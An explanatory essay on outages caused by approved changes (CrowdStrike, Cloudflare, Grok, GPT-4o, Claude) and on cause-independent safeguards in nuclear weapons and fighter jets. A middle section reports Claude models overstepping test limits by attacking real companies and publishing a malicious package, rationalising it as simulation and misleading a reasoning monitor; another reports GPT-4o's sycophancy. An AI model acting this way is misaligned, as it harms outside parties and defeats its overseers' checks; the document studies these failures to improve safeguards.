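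The rule files let CrowdStrike respond to new attacks without changing the program. Each rule contains patterns that Falcon compares with activity on the machine. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a definitions file gave this type of rule 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

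The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to look up the missing value. All 12 automated test cases and the first few rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers had a wildcard there, and a stress test used a rule written to match any possible value.

One of the new rules on 19 July had a real pattern in the 21st field. The form that engineers used to write rules included that field because it took its fields from the definitions file, which listed 21. Before release, a program called the validator compared the rule file with the same definitions file and passed it. On customers' machines, Falcon looked for the 21st value in a list of 20, read past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

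CrowdStrike also puts each version of Falcon through Microsoft's certification tests with the latest rule files at the time, so those tests could not include a rule written later. But the mismatch had been in the code since February, and a single test with a real pattern in the last field would have exposed it. Like the flawed rule on Qantas 72, the mismatch was harmless until something else went wrong.

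Affected machines crashed the next time Windows reported a message between programs, so the fault was noticeable without a monitor. Recovery was slower, with about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes began.

### Cloudflare: a file that outgrew its limit

Cloudflare relays traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks. One of its filters uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses to predict this. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network so that the filter can keep up with new bots.

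According to Cloudflare's (2025) account, published the same day, engineers began changing database permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025. Users already had implicit access to a second set of tables, which store the underlying data. The change made this access explicit so that engineers could control it more finely. Queries about the database's structure then began to list the second set as well. The query used to build the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying which set to use. It now returned duplicates, and the file more than doubled in size.

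The program that read the file had reserved memory for 200 features, and the model used about 60. The new file contained more than 200. Doubling the features in use would have given only about 120, and Cloudflare's account does not explain the difference. The program's check of the limit worked and returned an error, but the code had no way to handle that error, so the program stopped. Visitors to Cloudflare's customers' websites saw an error page.

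An older version of the program, which some customers still used, kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites with rules to block bots therefore turned away large numbers of real visitors. This failure was less visible, but not clearly better for those customers.

Cloudflare had introduced the permission change one part of the database at a time. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part that had already changed, so every five minutes the whole network received either a good file or a bad one, and it kept recovering and failing again. This pattern was very unusual for an internal error, and engineers at first suspected an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, failed at the same time.

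An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, within minutes of the first errors. Engineers spent nearly all of the next three hours finding the cause and preparing the repair. They put a good file in place at 14:30, and all services were normal at 17:06.

### Grok's instructions

A chatbot's system prompt is a configuration file in ordinary English. Changing a sentence in it can change every answer, even though the model's weights stay the same.

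In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new text was an instruction to give a particular answer on a political topic. The person who made the change, whom xAI did not name, had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes.

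NBC DFW reported that users noticed the odd answers that afternoon. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says the answers stopped within a few hours. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have people monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code elsewhere in the system had brought back a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. xAI tested the instructions by removing them in various combinations, and blamed three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so its replies to extremist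 posts were extremist too.

The update was live for 16 hours. xAI noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July, so Grok probably kept replying for at least three hours while engineers investigated. The statement describes no tests of the update before release.

The measures announced in May were aimed at employees editing the prompt without approval. In July, the instructions came from a change to the code instead. A published prompt helps outsiders only if it contains everything the model receives. A reviewer who reads only changes to the prompt will miss code that adds text to it.

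### An update that users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, changed the model itself through further training. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the company ran on a model update. Automated tests covered mathematics, programming, conversation and personality. Safety evaluations tested mostly for direct harm by malicious users. Experts talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users liked the new model. Some experts thought its behaviour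 "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings favour agreeable answers.

If this is right, the A/B test could hardly have caught the fault. It relied partly on the same kind of rating as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please its raters would do well in it. Similarly, an automatic test that used the reversed score in 2019 would have approved the reversed model. The only check that gave any warning was the experts' judgment, which did not depend on users' ratings.

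OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and users' comments had made it clear that something was wrong. Engineers changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt was the fastest remedy available, but a prompt change can also cause problems quickly.

### Six changes that made Claude worse

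Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, has published two accounts of changes that made Claude's answers worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* appeared in September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* appeared in April 2026. The second is mainly about Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

| Change | Introduced | Main correction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
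| Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | worse answers; 0.8% of requests to one model at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code |
| New code for choosing each token | 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | the likeliest token sometimes dropped out |
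| Lower default for how long Claude Code thinks | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | answers that users found less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | forgetful, repetitive behaviour |
| A prompt limiting the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | a 3% drop on one evaluation |

In 2025, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases, in which a small group receives a change first. These missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer can still be right. Users began complaining in early August. The complaints looked like the usual variation at first, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

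The third fault appeared after engineers removed a workaround. They had added it in December 2024 because the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and they removed it in August after fixing what they thought was the cause. They didn't know that the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast method of finding the most likely tokens. This method occasionally returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. Like some of the faulty chips at ByteDance, the bug behaved differently when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

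The 2026 fault with idle sessions got past even more checks. When a user came back after more than an hour away, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning every turn for the rest of the session. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as tests of single components and of the whole system, and Anthropic's staff had used it without catching the bug. Two unrelated experiments inside the company then made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic says that specific examples sent in by users made it possible to find and fix the problems.

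Anthropic deliberately lowered the default thinking time. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and it judged that users would accept this, but they didn't. No test for faults would have prevented that decision, because the setting did what its designers expected.

### Simulated attacks on real companies

A configuration error can also make a safety test itself dangerous. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computers by having it retrieve a hidden piece of text from a machine in a fictional company's network. The prompt said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

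*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during such tests. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, it found a real company with the same name and attacked it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public collection from which most users of the Python programming language install software, and 15 real systems ran it.

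Neither Anthropic nor its partner, Irregular, had known about the open connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April. Anthropic found them on 24 July, and only because OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had broken out of a test prompted a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected companies, and neither had noticed anything. The review missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including a fourth incident from January that was discovered in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

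Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test records, after the tests were over. The first three incidents involved six runs. Reviewing a random 5% of runs would have about a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of missing all six. Reviewing every run automatically would have been much more likely to reveal the problem in April.

People disagree about how far the misconfiguration explains the attacks, and Anthropic has changed its own view. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because its computers gave the year as 2026.

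To test these explanations, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the middle of the incidents and edited the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after seeing hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the signs that the situation was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. These experiments support the September view. But if the connection had been closed, the same reasoning could not have harmed anyone outside the test, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened. The misconfiguration exposed a weakness already in the models, and Anthropic says its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

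### Do changes cause most major outages?

The cases so far are not enough to test Gwern's claim, because they are all failures caused by changes and don't show how many failures have other causes. Testing it requires figures for outages in general.

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) cites a report from the software company Splunk that attributes 43% of incidents to problems with networks and the IT environment, about 30% to cybersecurity, and 24% to failures of applications or infrastructure. These categories describe where a failure occurred, not whether a recent change caused it. The 43% could include a new network setting, a worn-out router and a cut cable. Assuming that operators' changes caused none of the cybersecurity incidents, they could account for anywhere from 0% to 67% of the total. The figures are therefore consistent with Gwern's "large share"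 but also with a small one.

Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. A software bug might have arrived in an update the day before or been there for years, so this doesn't settle whether changes made after testing caused the outages either. It does suggest that a fair number of major outages have physical causes.

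Changes continued to cause serious outages in 2026. On 3 February, OpenAI released a configuration change that supplied an unexpected type of data to a critical part of ChatGPT. The change had worked in a test environment and in internal use, but after its release many people could no longer log in. In November, a global outage disrupted Microsoft's workplace services. Ayobami (2026) reported in *Global outage* that Microsoft blamed a recent network change.

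In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) counted nine outages between 12 and 17 November, including Microsoft's and others at United, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Anthropic. According to press reports, none was an attack. Bank executives and the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly told Congress that the outages were connected with work to fix security weaknesses. If so, changes intended to make systems safer caused a series of failures. But Hochstein found explicit reports of such work for only one of the nine outages, the NSA's own.

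Even a reliable percentage of outages caused by changes would not show how likely a single change is to cause one. Suppose a company makes 100,000 changes a year and has ten major outages, seven of them caused by changes. Changes then cause 70% of its major outages, but only about one change in 14,000 causes one. Its engineers see thousands of harmless changes for every major outage, which makes it easy to approve the next change without careful review.

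### Why an integrity check accepts a wrong setting

An integrity check compares data with a trusted reference. For a configuration file, the usual method is a digital signature. The company signs the file's hash with a secret key, and each machine uses the matching public key to confirm that its copy is the one the company signed.

Suppose an engineer types 2,000 in a file where the limit should be 200, and a colleague approves it. The company signs the file, and every machine accepts it because it is the file the company signed. If someone then changed the value back to 200 on one machine, the hash would change and the machine would reject the corrected file as corrupted.

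The same applies to most of the cases above. Machines running CrowdStrike's software crashed on the rule file that the company had released, and GPT-4o's weights were the ones training had produced. Airlines that installed version L104 on their A320s had the software Airbus intended. In both Grok episodes, hashes of the model's weights would have matched throughout, because only the instructions changed.

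The Grok incident in May is the exception, because nobody with authority had approved the new prompt. A server that accepted only prompts signed by a reviewer would have rejected it. Signatures can therefore enforce the approval process, but they cannot stop reviewers from approving a bad prompt.

Engineers can catch a wrong setting that somebody has approved only by checking its content or its effect. They can require a value to lie between two limits, or load the file on a test machine and see whether it crashes. These checks also depend on a reference, here a description of what is acceptable. CrowdStrike's validator checked the contents of the rule file against an incorrect description of an acceptable rule.

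### Treating settings as code

Programmers record every change to their code, have a colleague review it and run automatic tests before release. Companies often handle settings less strictly because settings are supposed to be quick to change. CrowdStrike stresses that its rule files are configuration data, not code, but an update to them still crashed machines.

After the crash, CrowdStrike began holding its rule files to a standard closer to the one for code. Its build tools now check that the definitions and the program use the same number of fields, which would have exposed the mismatch in February. Automatic tests try a real pattern in every field. New test procedures cover every new rule, whereas CrowdStrike previously tested one sample rule when it introduced a rule type.

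Cloudflare plans to check the files that its own systems generate as strictly as files from users. Its outage shows why a size limit needs a safe response when a file exceeds it. The limit of 200 features kept the program from using too much memory, but the network failed because the program had no instructions for handling a larger file. It could have rejected the new file, raised an alarm and kept using the one from five minutes earlier, which would have left the bot scores slightly out of date. A second limit, applied where Cloudflare creates the file, could have kept the bad version from leaving the database.

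CrowdStrike added a similar check to Falcon, which now confirms that a value exists before trying to read it. Such a check works regardless of why the file is bad, even if a faulty validator let it through.

Two-person approval means that nobody can put a change into effect alone. It would have stopped the change to Grok's prompt in May, but only if software had enforced it, since xAI already had a review process on paper. It would have done little against the other faults, because OpenAI's staff discussed the GPT-4o update before deciding to release it, and several reviewers approved the change that deleted Claude's reasoning.

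AI reviewers may find some problems that people miss. Anthropic later gave two of its models the code containing that bug, along with the surrounding code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it is a single case in which the engineers already knew there was a bug, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on harmless changes.

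### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged release, a change goes first to a small group of machines, then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike did not release its rule files this way before July 2024. Suppose a company has 5 million machines and sends each new file to 1% of them first. A file that crashes every machine it reaches would then crash 50,000 instead of 5 million. A first stage of even ten minutes would probably have been enough to reveal the fault, since Falcon crashed as soon as it tried to apply the new rule.

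The main argument against releasing changes in stages is the delay. CrowdStrike's rules and Cloudflare's feature file are meant to help the companies respond quickly to new attacks, and most customers lack the new protection during the wait. The delay is worthwhile if the expected damage from a bad file is greater than the expected damage from attacks during that time. This is nearly always true for a ten-minute stage, but for a two-day stage it depends on the attack.

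However, short stages miss faults that take longer to appear. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a 30-minute stage could not have revealed it. For changes that might make Claude less intelligent, Anthropic now plans "soak periods", in which a change stays with a limited group for a while before wider release.

The stages also have to cover everything a change affects. Cloudflare updated its database in stages, but the feature file from the updated part went to the entire network within minutes. Releasing the file in stages too would have confined the damage to a few machines and left engineers with healthy ones for comparison.

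### Going back to the last good version

With automatic rollback, a program restores the previous settings when errors rise after a change. Cloudflare's automated test detected the failure at 11:31. If it had triggered a rollback, most of the disruption could have ended within minutes instead of at 14:30. The program would also have had to stop the database from creating new files, because the next one, five minutes later, might have been just as bad.

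An automatic rollback needs a signal that clearly separates good changes from bad ones, such as crashes or error pages. The sycophantic GPT-4o update gave no such signal, since the model kept answering and the users who had tried it beforehand liked it. A rollback program that used their ratings might have classified the update as a success.

The machine must also be able to receive the old version. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so a machine that crashes each time Falcon reads the bad file may never run long enough to download a good one. This probably explains much of the ten-day recovery. A program can avoid the problem by keeping the previous file on the machine and switching back to it after, say, two crashes in a row.

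In February 2026, OpenAI's engineers switched off a faulty feature about 50 minutes after the trouble began, and most regions recovered at once. But people who could not log in had kept trying, and the extra traffic slowed the system that distributes settings, so the correction took two hours longer to reach one region. A rollback can get stuck if it uses the same channel as the bad change and that channel fails.

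### Testing again after every change

Claude Code's system prompt of 16 April 2026 told Claude to use no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final answer. The prompt had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later ran more evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the line setting the word limits. Anthropic now runs a broader set of evaluations for every change to the prompt.

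Whether an evaluation can show such a drop depends on its size. Suppose that a model answers a share a of the questions correctly, and that engineers test it on n questions before a change and on n different ones after it. By chance alone, the difference between the two scores typically varies by

√(2a(1 − a) / n)

To stand out, a real drop D should be at least twice this large, which requires

n = 8a(1 − a) / D²

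questions each time. For a model that gets 80% right, a drop of 3 percentage points requires about 1,400 questions.

The routing fault of August 2025 was much harder to detect because it affected only 0.8% of requests at first. If the wrong server lowered accuracy on those requests by 20 points (an invented figure), the overall score would have fallen by 0.16 points, and detecting that drop would have taken about 500,000 questions. In the worst hour, when the fault affected 16% of requests, the score would have fallen by 3.2 points, and 1,250 questions would have been enough. Asking the same questions in both tests reduces these numbers, but detecting a small drop still takes far more questions than detecting a large one.

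Test questions must also take the same route as users' requests, because an evaluation that goes straight to a correctly configured server will never encounter a routing error, however many questions it includes. Anthropic therefore decided to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which needs far fewer examples because even one Thai word in the middle of an English answer is suspicious.

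None of the evaluation questions for the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy, so adding more questions like them would not have revealed it. OpenAI has since added a sycophancy evaluation to its release process and now allows experts' impressions to block a release even when evaluation results are good.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's cybersecurity tests had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed. This can be as simple as trying to reach an outside website from inside the test. A monitor also watches the model's actions and ends the run if the model goes beyond the permitted targets.

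Anthropic tested several types of monitor on the records of the incidents. One that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the attack by Mythos 5, because the model's argument that everything was simulated also misled the monitor. The new monitors that can block an action before it takes effect reliably caught such behaviour.

Anthropic also now advises writing "You should not access the internet" in test prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording became false when somebody misconfigured the network, and it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. The new instruction applies whether or not the model has a connection.

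## Safeguards that do not depend on the cause: nuclear weapons and ground-collision avoidance

An instruction protects people only if the model follows it. The engineers responsible for the safety of American nuclear weapons could not use instructions to control a fire or a plane crash, and they could not foresee every accident. After several accidents had shown how easily the earlier safeguards failed, they eventually designed ones that should work whatever has gone wrong.

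### One switch at Goldsboro

Crews of the first American atomic bombs kept the nuclear core apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. In the late 1950s the military moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, which leave the factory with the nuclear material inside and so are ready sooner. Switches and sensors then had to keep electricity from the detonators. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because four separate control mechanisms had to operate first. Their papers are in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

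On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in flight over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Each was about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). As the aircraft broke up, the cords for arming the bombs pulled out their safety pins. One bomb then went through most of the steps of a real attack. Its generator started, its parachute opened, and it landed almost undamaged. It did not explode because one switch was still set to "safe".

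In 1969, Parker Jones reviewed the accident. He supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers much of each weapon. He found that the breakup and the fall had damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, leaving "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" to prevent a catastrophe.

The second bomb's parachute did not open, so a timer never started the high-voltage battery that the bomb needed to explode. The crash broke the bomb apart and turned its arming switch to "armed", while also wrecking the electrical contacts inside the switch. This bomb was not close to detonating, but it showed that a crash could move the kind of switch that had saved the first one.

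The switch on the first bomb worked as its designers intended, so the outcome was not pure luck, but the switch was a poor last safeguard. A 28-volt signal from the aircraft could arm many switches of this type, and a loose wire could supply that voltage. Jones knew of several flights on which a short circuit or a crew member's mistake had left the switch armed. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, later said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented an explosion.

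The accident defeated three of the four mechanisms at once, a common-cause failure, so the chance of an explosion was the chance that the fourth would fail too.

### The limits set in 1968

Officials had already tried to decide how much risk was acceptable. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by the Sandia engineer Jason Weaver, describes a Defense Department study which assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended a maximum probability of 1 in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 per year for atomic bombs. Agencies then quoted probabilities without making clear whether they were for one weapon or all of them, for a year or a lifetime, or whether they assumed an accident had already happened.

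In 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, settled the matter with two limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation:

- in normal storage and operation, 1 in a billion over the lifetime of each weapon;
- in an accident, 1 in a million per weapon for each accident.

Both limits apply until the weapon receives the first signal to arm. Walske also required the chance of a nuclear explosion to be below 1 in a million if the weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a fire. Weaver quotes the two limits and reports that essentially the same standards still apply.

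The National Security Archive, summarising a Sandia history from 1987, gives a different version, which limits the annual risk to 1 in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. The two versions set similar limits. A risk of 1 in a million spread over 10,000 weapons is 1 in 10 billion per weapon per year, or 1 in a billion over ten years. If one weapon a year is in an accident, a limit of 1 in a million per accident also gives 1 in a million per year. Walske's wording is more useful to an engineer because it does not depend on the number of weapons or accidents.

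Under the 3/n rule, it would take 3 million accidents without a detonation to show from experience that a weapon meets the accident limit. The United States had just over 30 nuclear weapon accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960, and the early ones involved bombs whose cores were stored separately. Sandia's new safety department saw that the accident record could not show whether weapons met the limit, and began to study how components behave when they burn or break.

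The results shocked even the safety engineers. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and impacts and stray signals forced switches closed. The department filled a room with burned circuit boards to show managers and visiting officials what had happened to parts meant to block electricity.

### Strong links and weak links

Within two years Sandia had a new approach, called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. Its designers start from the fact that every accidental detonation requires the right kind of energy to reach a firing component that still works.

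Designers first enclose the detonators and other critical components in a metal barrier that keeps electricity out. Sandia calls the enclosed space an exclusion region. The barrier needs an entrance for the real arming signal, and this entrance is guarded by a strong link, a mechanical switch that opens the way only after receiving a particular complicated pattern called the unique signal. The pattern comes from the aircraft or missile crew when they arm the weapon on purpose, and the weapon itself does not contain it. If the strong link receives a wrong pattern, it locks permanently in the safe position.

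Suppose the pattern consists of 24 pulses, each long or short. A random series of 24 pulses would have a 1 in 2^24 chance of matching it, or about 1 in 17 million. Because the switch locks after a mistake, an accident can produce only one attempt. A short circuit is less likely to match the pattern than random pulses are, since it tends to repeat the same pulse or produce a steady voltage, which would have been enough to operate the switches at Goldsboro.

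No barrier can survive every fire, and fires are among the most common accidents with nuclear weapons. Designers therefore make sure that a component needed for detonation, called the weak link, fails before the barrier does. They build it with a material that melts at a fairly low temperature, permanently disabling it. The table shows the order of events in a fire, using invented temperatures. The weak link fails at 250°C, while the strong link and barrier hold up to 600°C.

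| Temperature | Weak link | Strong link and barrier | Why the weapon cannot detonate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100°C | works | hold | no signal can get in |
| 400°C | destroyed | hold | no signal can get in, and nothing is left to fire |
| 800°C | destroyed | may fail | a signal might get in, but nothing is left to fire |

A detonation needs a working weak link and an open path at the same moment, and in this example no temperature allows both.

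This removes the need to list every possible cause. To assess the old designs, engineers had to imagine each accident and trace where the current might go, and the burned circuit boards showed that nobody could. In the new design, the source of the stray current doesn't matter. It could be a crash, lightning, a technician's mistake or a bored crew member playing with the controls, which Weaver mentions as a real hazard of the old switches. Engineers can focus on a barrier, a few switches and a melting point instead of the whole aircraft and everything that could happen to it.

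### What the design still assumes

A fire rarely heats a weapon evenly. If one side reaches 700°C while the weak link on the other side is still at 200°C, the strong link could fail first. The order in the table holds only if the designers placed the parts so that they heat up together, the factory used the right material, and the material has not changed with age. Sandia therefore tests components, simulates fires and crashes, and inspects weapons from the stockpile.

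The limits also refer to accidents described in an official document for each weapon. With this design, engineers don't have to list causes, but they still have to decide how hot a fire and how hard an impact to plan for.

The largest assumption is that the safeguards fail independently. Nobody can test one device enough to show that it fails less than once in a million accidents, so a weapon contains several sets of barriers and links, one inside another. Weaver explains that if each set fails in 1 accident in 1,000, two sets both fail in 1 accident in a million and three all fail in 1 in a billion. Those figures are correct only if the sets fail for unrelated reasons. If 1% of one set's failures also defeat the other two, all three fail in at least 1 accident in 100,000, ten times the one-in-a-million limit. The limit allows fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 to be shared. No test could directly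 establish such a small share, so the argument for it has to rest on physics, such as the use of different mechanisms and materials in each set. Weaver acknowledges that independence becomes harder to achieve as designs become more complex.

The strong link does not protect against bad orders. If a crew sends the unique signal because of a false warning of attack, the switch opens as designed, much as a computer accepts a wrong setting that has a valid signature.

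The new design was also slow to reach the weapons. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts could not calculate how unsafe some weapons would be in an accident and named four types that needed urgent attention. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that further study was acceptable because no weapon had detonated accidentally. Weaver reports that only half the stockpile had the new safeguards by 1990, more than twenty years after the first proposals.

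One quick remedy was to reduce the number of accidents. For much of the 1960s, the Air Force kept bombers carrying nuclear weapons in the air around the clock. It stopped the day after a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland in January 1968. In the two-term formula for risk, ending these flights lowered L, the chance that a dangerous fault arises after the check, while strong and weak links lower S, the chance that nothing stops the fault.

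Rowan points out in *A Perfect Record* that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, but adds that nobody can remove the risk entirely. Weaver is confident in the present design, as one might expect of a Sandia engineer, but participants at a 2012 workshop co-organised by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of nuclear policy, were not greatly worried about the safety of existing warheads either.

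### Can safeguards cause accidents?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan doubted that adding safeguards reliably makes a dangerous system safer. He applied a theory by the sociologist Charles Perrow to nuclear weapons. Perrow had argued that in complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another, small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody planned for. Every safeguard adds parts and connections, which create new ways for failures to combine.

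Sagan's best example is the Thule crash. The bomber was there as a safeguard against a false alarm. It watched the base's early-warning radar so that if commanders lost contact with the base, they could find out whether it was under attack or just had a communication fault. If one of the bomber's own bombs had exploded near the base, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent together, as they would in a Soviet attack. Sandia had warned in a 1959 study that an accident "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war".

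In later work Sagan identified two further problems, both due to people. Someone who knows that others are also checking may check less carefully, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks. For example, if a better switch halves the danger on each flight but commanders respond by flying three times as many armed bombers, the total risk goes up by half. The Joint Chiefs' confidence in their four mechanisms may have led them to take more risks, since the same set of papers called for part of the bomber force to be fully armed and on continual alert.

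Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley had studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited constant training, spare staff and equipment, and a culture in which people report their own mistakes. La Porte objected that Sagan had turned these observations into a rival theory that organisations could achieve almost perfect safety, which the group had never claimed. Others have complained that Perrow's theory is hard to test, because people can attribute any accident to the system's complexity and any long period without one to luck.

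The absence of accidental detonations, which defenders of the arsenal can also cite, proves little about the risk of very rare events. Sagan replied to that argument by examining near misses, which seem to be better evidence, and found many more than he had expected.

Sagan's argument applies to some safeguards much more than others. A safeguard that can only prevent things is easier to trust than one that can take action. The bomber at Thule could fly, crash and explode, whereas a weak link can only melt, and if it fails at the wrong time, the weapon becomes a dud. When Sandia wanted to add sensors to missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that another switch would make the weapons less reliable. But a dud is a far smaller accident than an unintended nuclear explosion. Software version L104 on the Airbus A320 was closer to the bomber, because the protection it added could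 act on the controls and appears to have introduced a new fault.

### Pulling up at the last moment

Some dangers require a safeguard to act. Switching something off cannot save an aircraft diving toward a mountain, so the F-16, an American fighter jet, has an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) that briefly takes control from the pilot. The US Air Force began installing it in September 2014.

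Most of the accidents that automatic ground-collision avoidance is meant to prevent happen in aircraft that are working perfectly. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns, when acceleration drains blood from the brain. They can also lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they forget the ground. A Lockheed Martin manager says in *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (Defense One, 2020), an article the company sponsored, that the system protects pilots whether they are distracted, overloaded or unconscious. It should also help when a faulty instrument misleads the pilot, as long as the system's own data are correct and the flight controls still work.

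The program repeats four steps throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path of the aircraft over the next few seconds.
2. It compares this path with the terrain below, using GPS and a stored digital map.
3. It calculates whether an automatic recovery started now would still clear the ground, and waits as long as there is time to spare.
4. At the last safe moment, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls the nose up, then returns control to the pilot.

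A simplified calculation shows how late that moment is. An aircraft at speed v dives at an angle γ. It takes t seconds to roll upright and then pulls up along a circular arc with an acceleration a. The height it needs is

h = v × t × sin γ + (v² / a) × (1 − cos γ) + b

The first term is the height lost during the roll, the second is the height lost in the arc, and b is a safety margin. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second, with a one-second roll, a pull of four times the acceleration of gravity and a margin of 50 metres. It loses 177 metres in the roll and 467 in the arc, so the recovery has to begin at about 690 metres. Without the recovery, the aircraft would hit the ground from that height in just under four seconds.

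Fighter pilots dive steeply and fly low on purpose, so a program that stepped in early would keep interrupting them. Waiting gives a pilot who has noticed the danger time to react first. Almost any pilot who has not pulled up by the time the program acts is unable to or has made a mistake, so it does not need to determine which. Each extra 100 metres of margin in the example would make the program act about 0.6 seconds sooner and interrupt more pilots who were about to pull up anyway.

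### Pilots saved, and crashes that still happened

On 5 May 2016, a pilot from an allied air force passed out during a training manoeuvre. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, the ground-collision avoidance system rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it. The system did the same in the first recorded save, described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, although that pilot was awake and had stayed too long in a steep strafing dive, a gun attack on a ground target.

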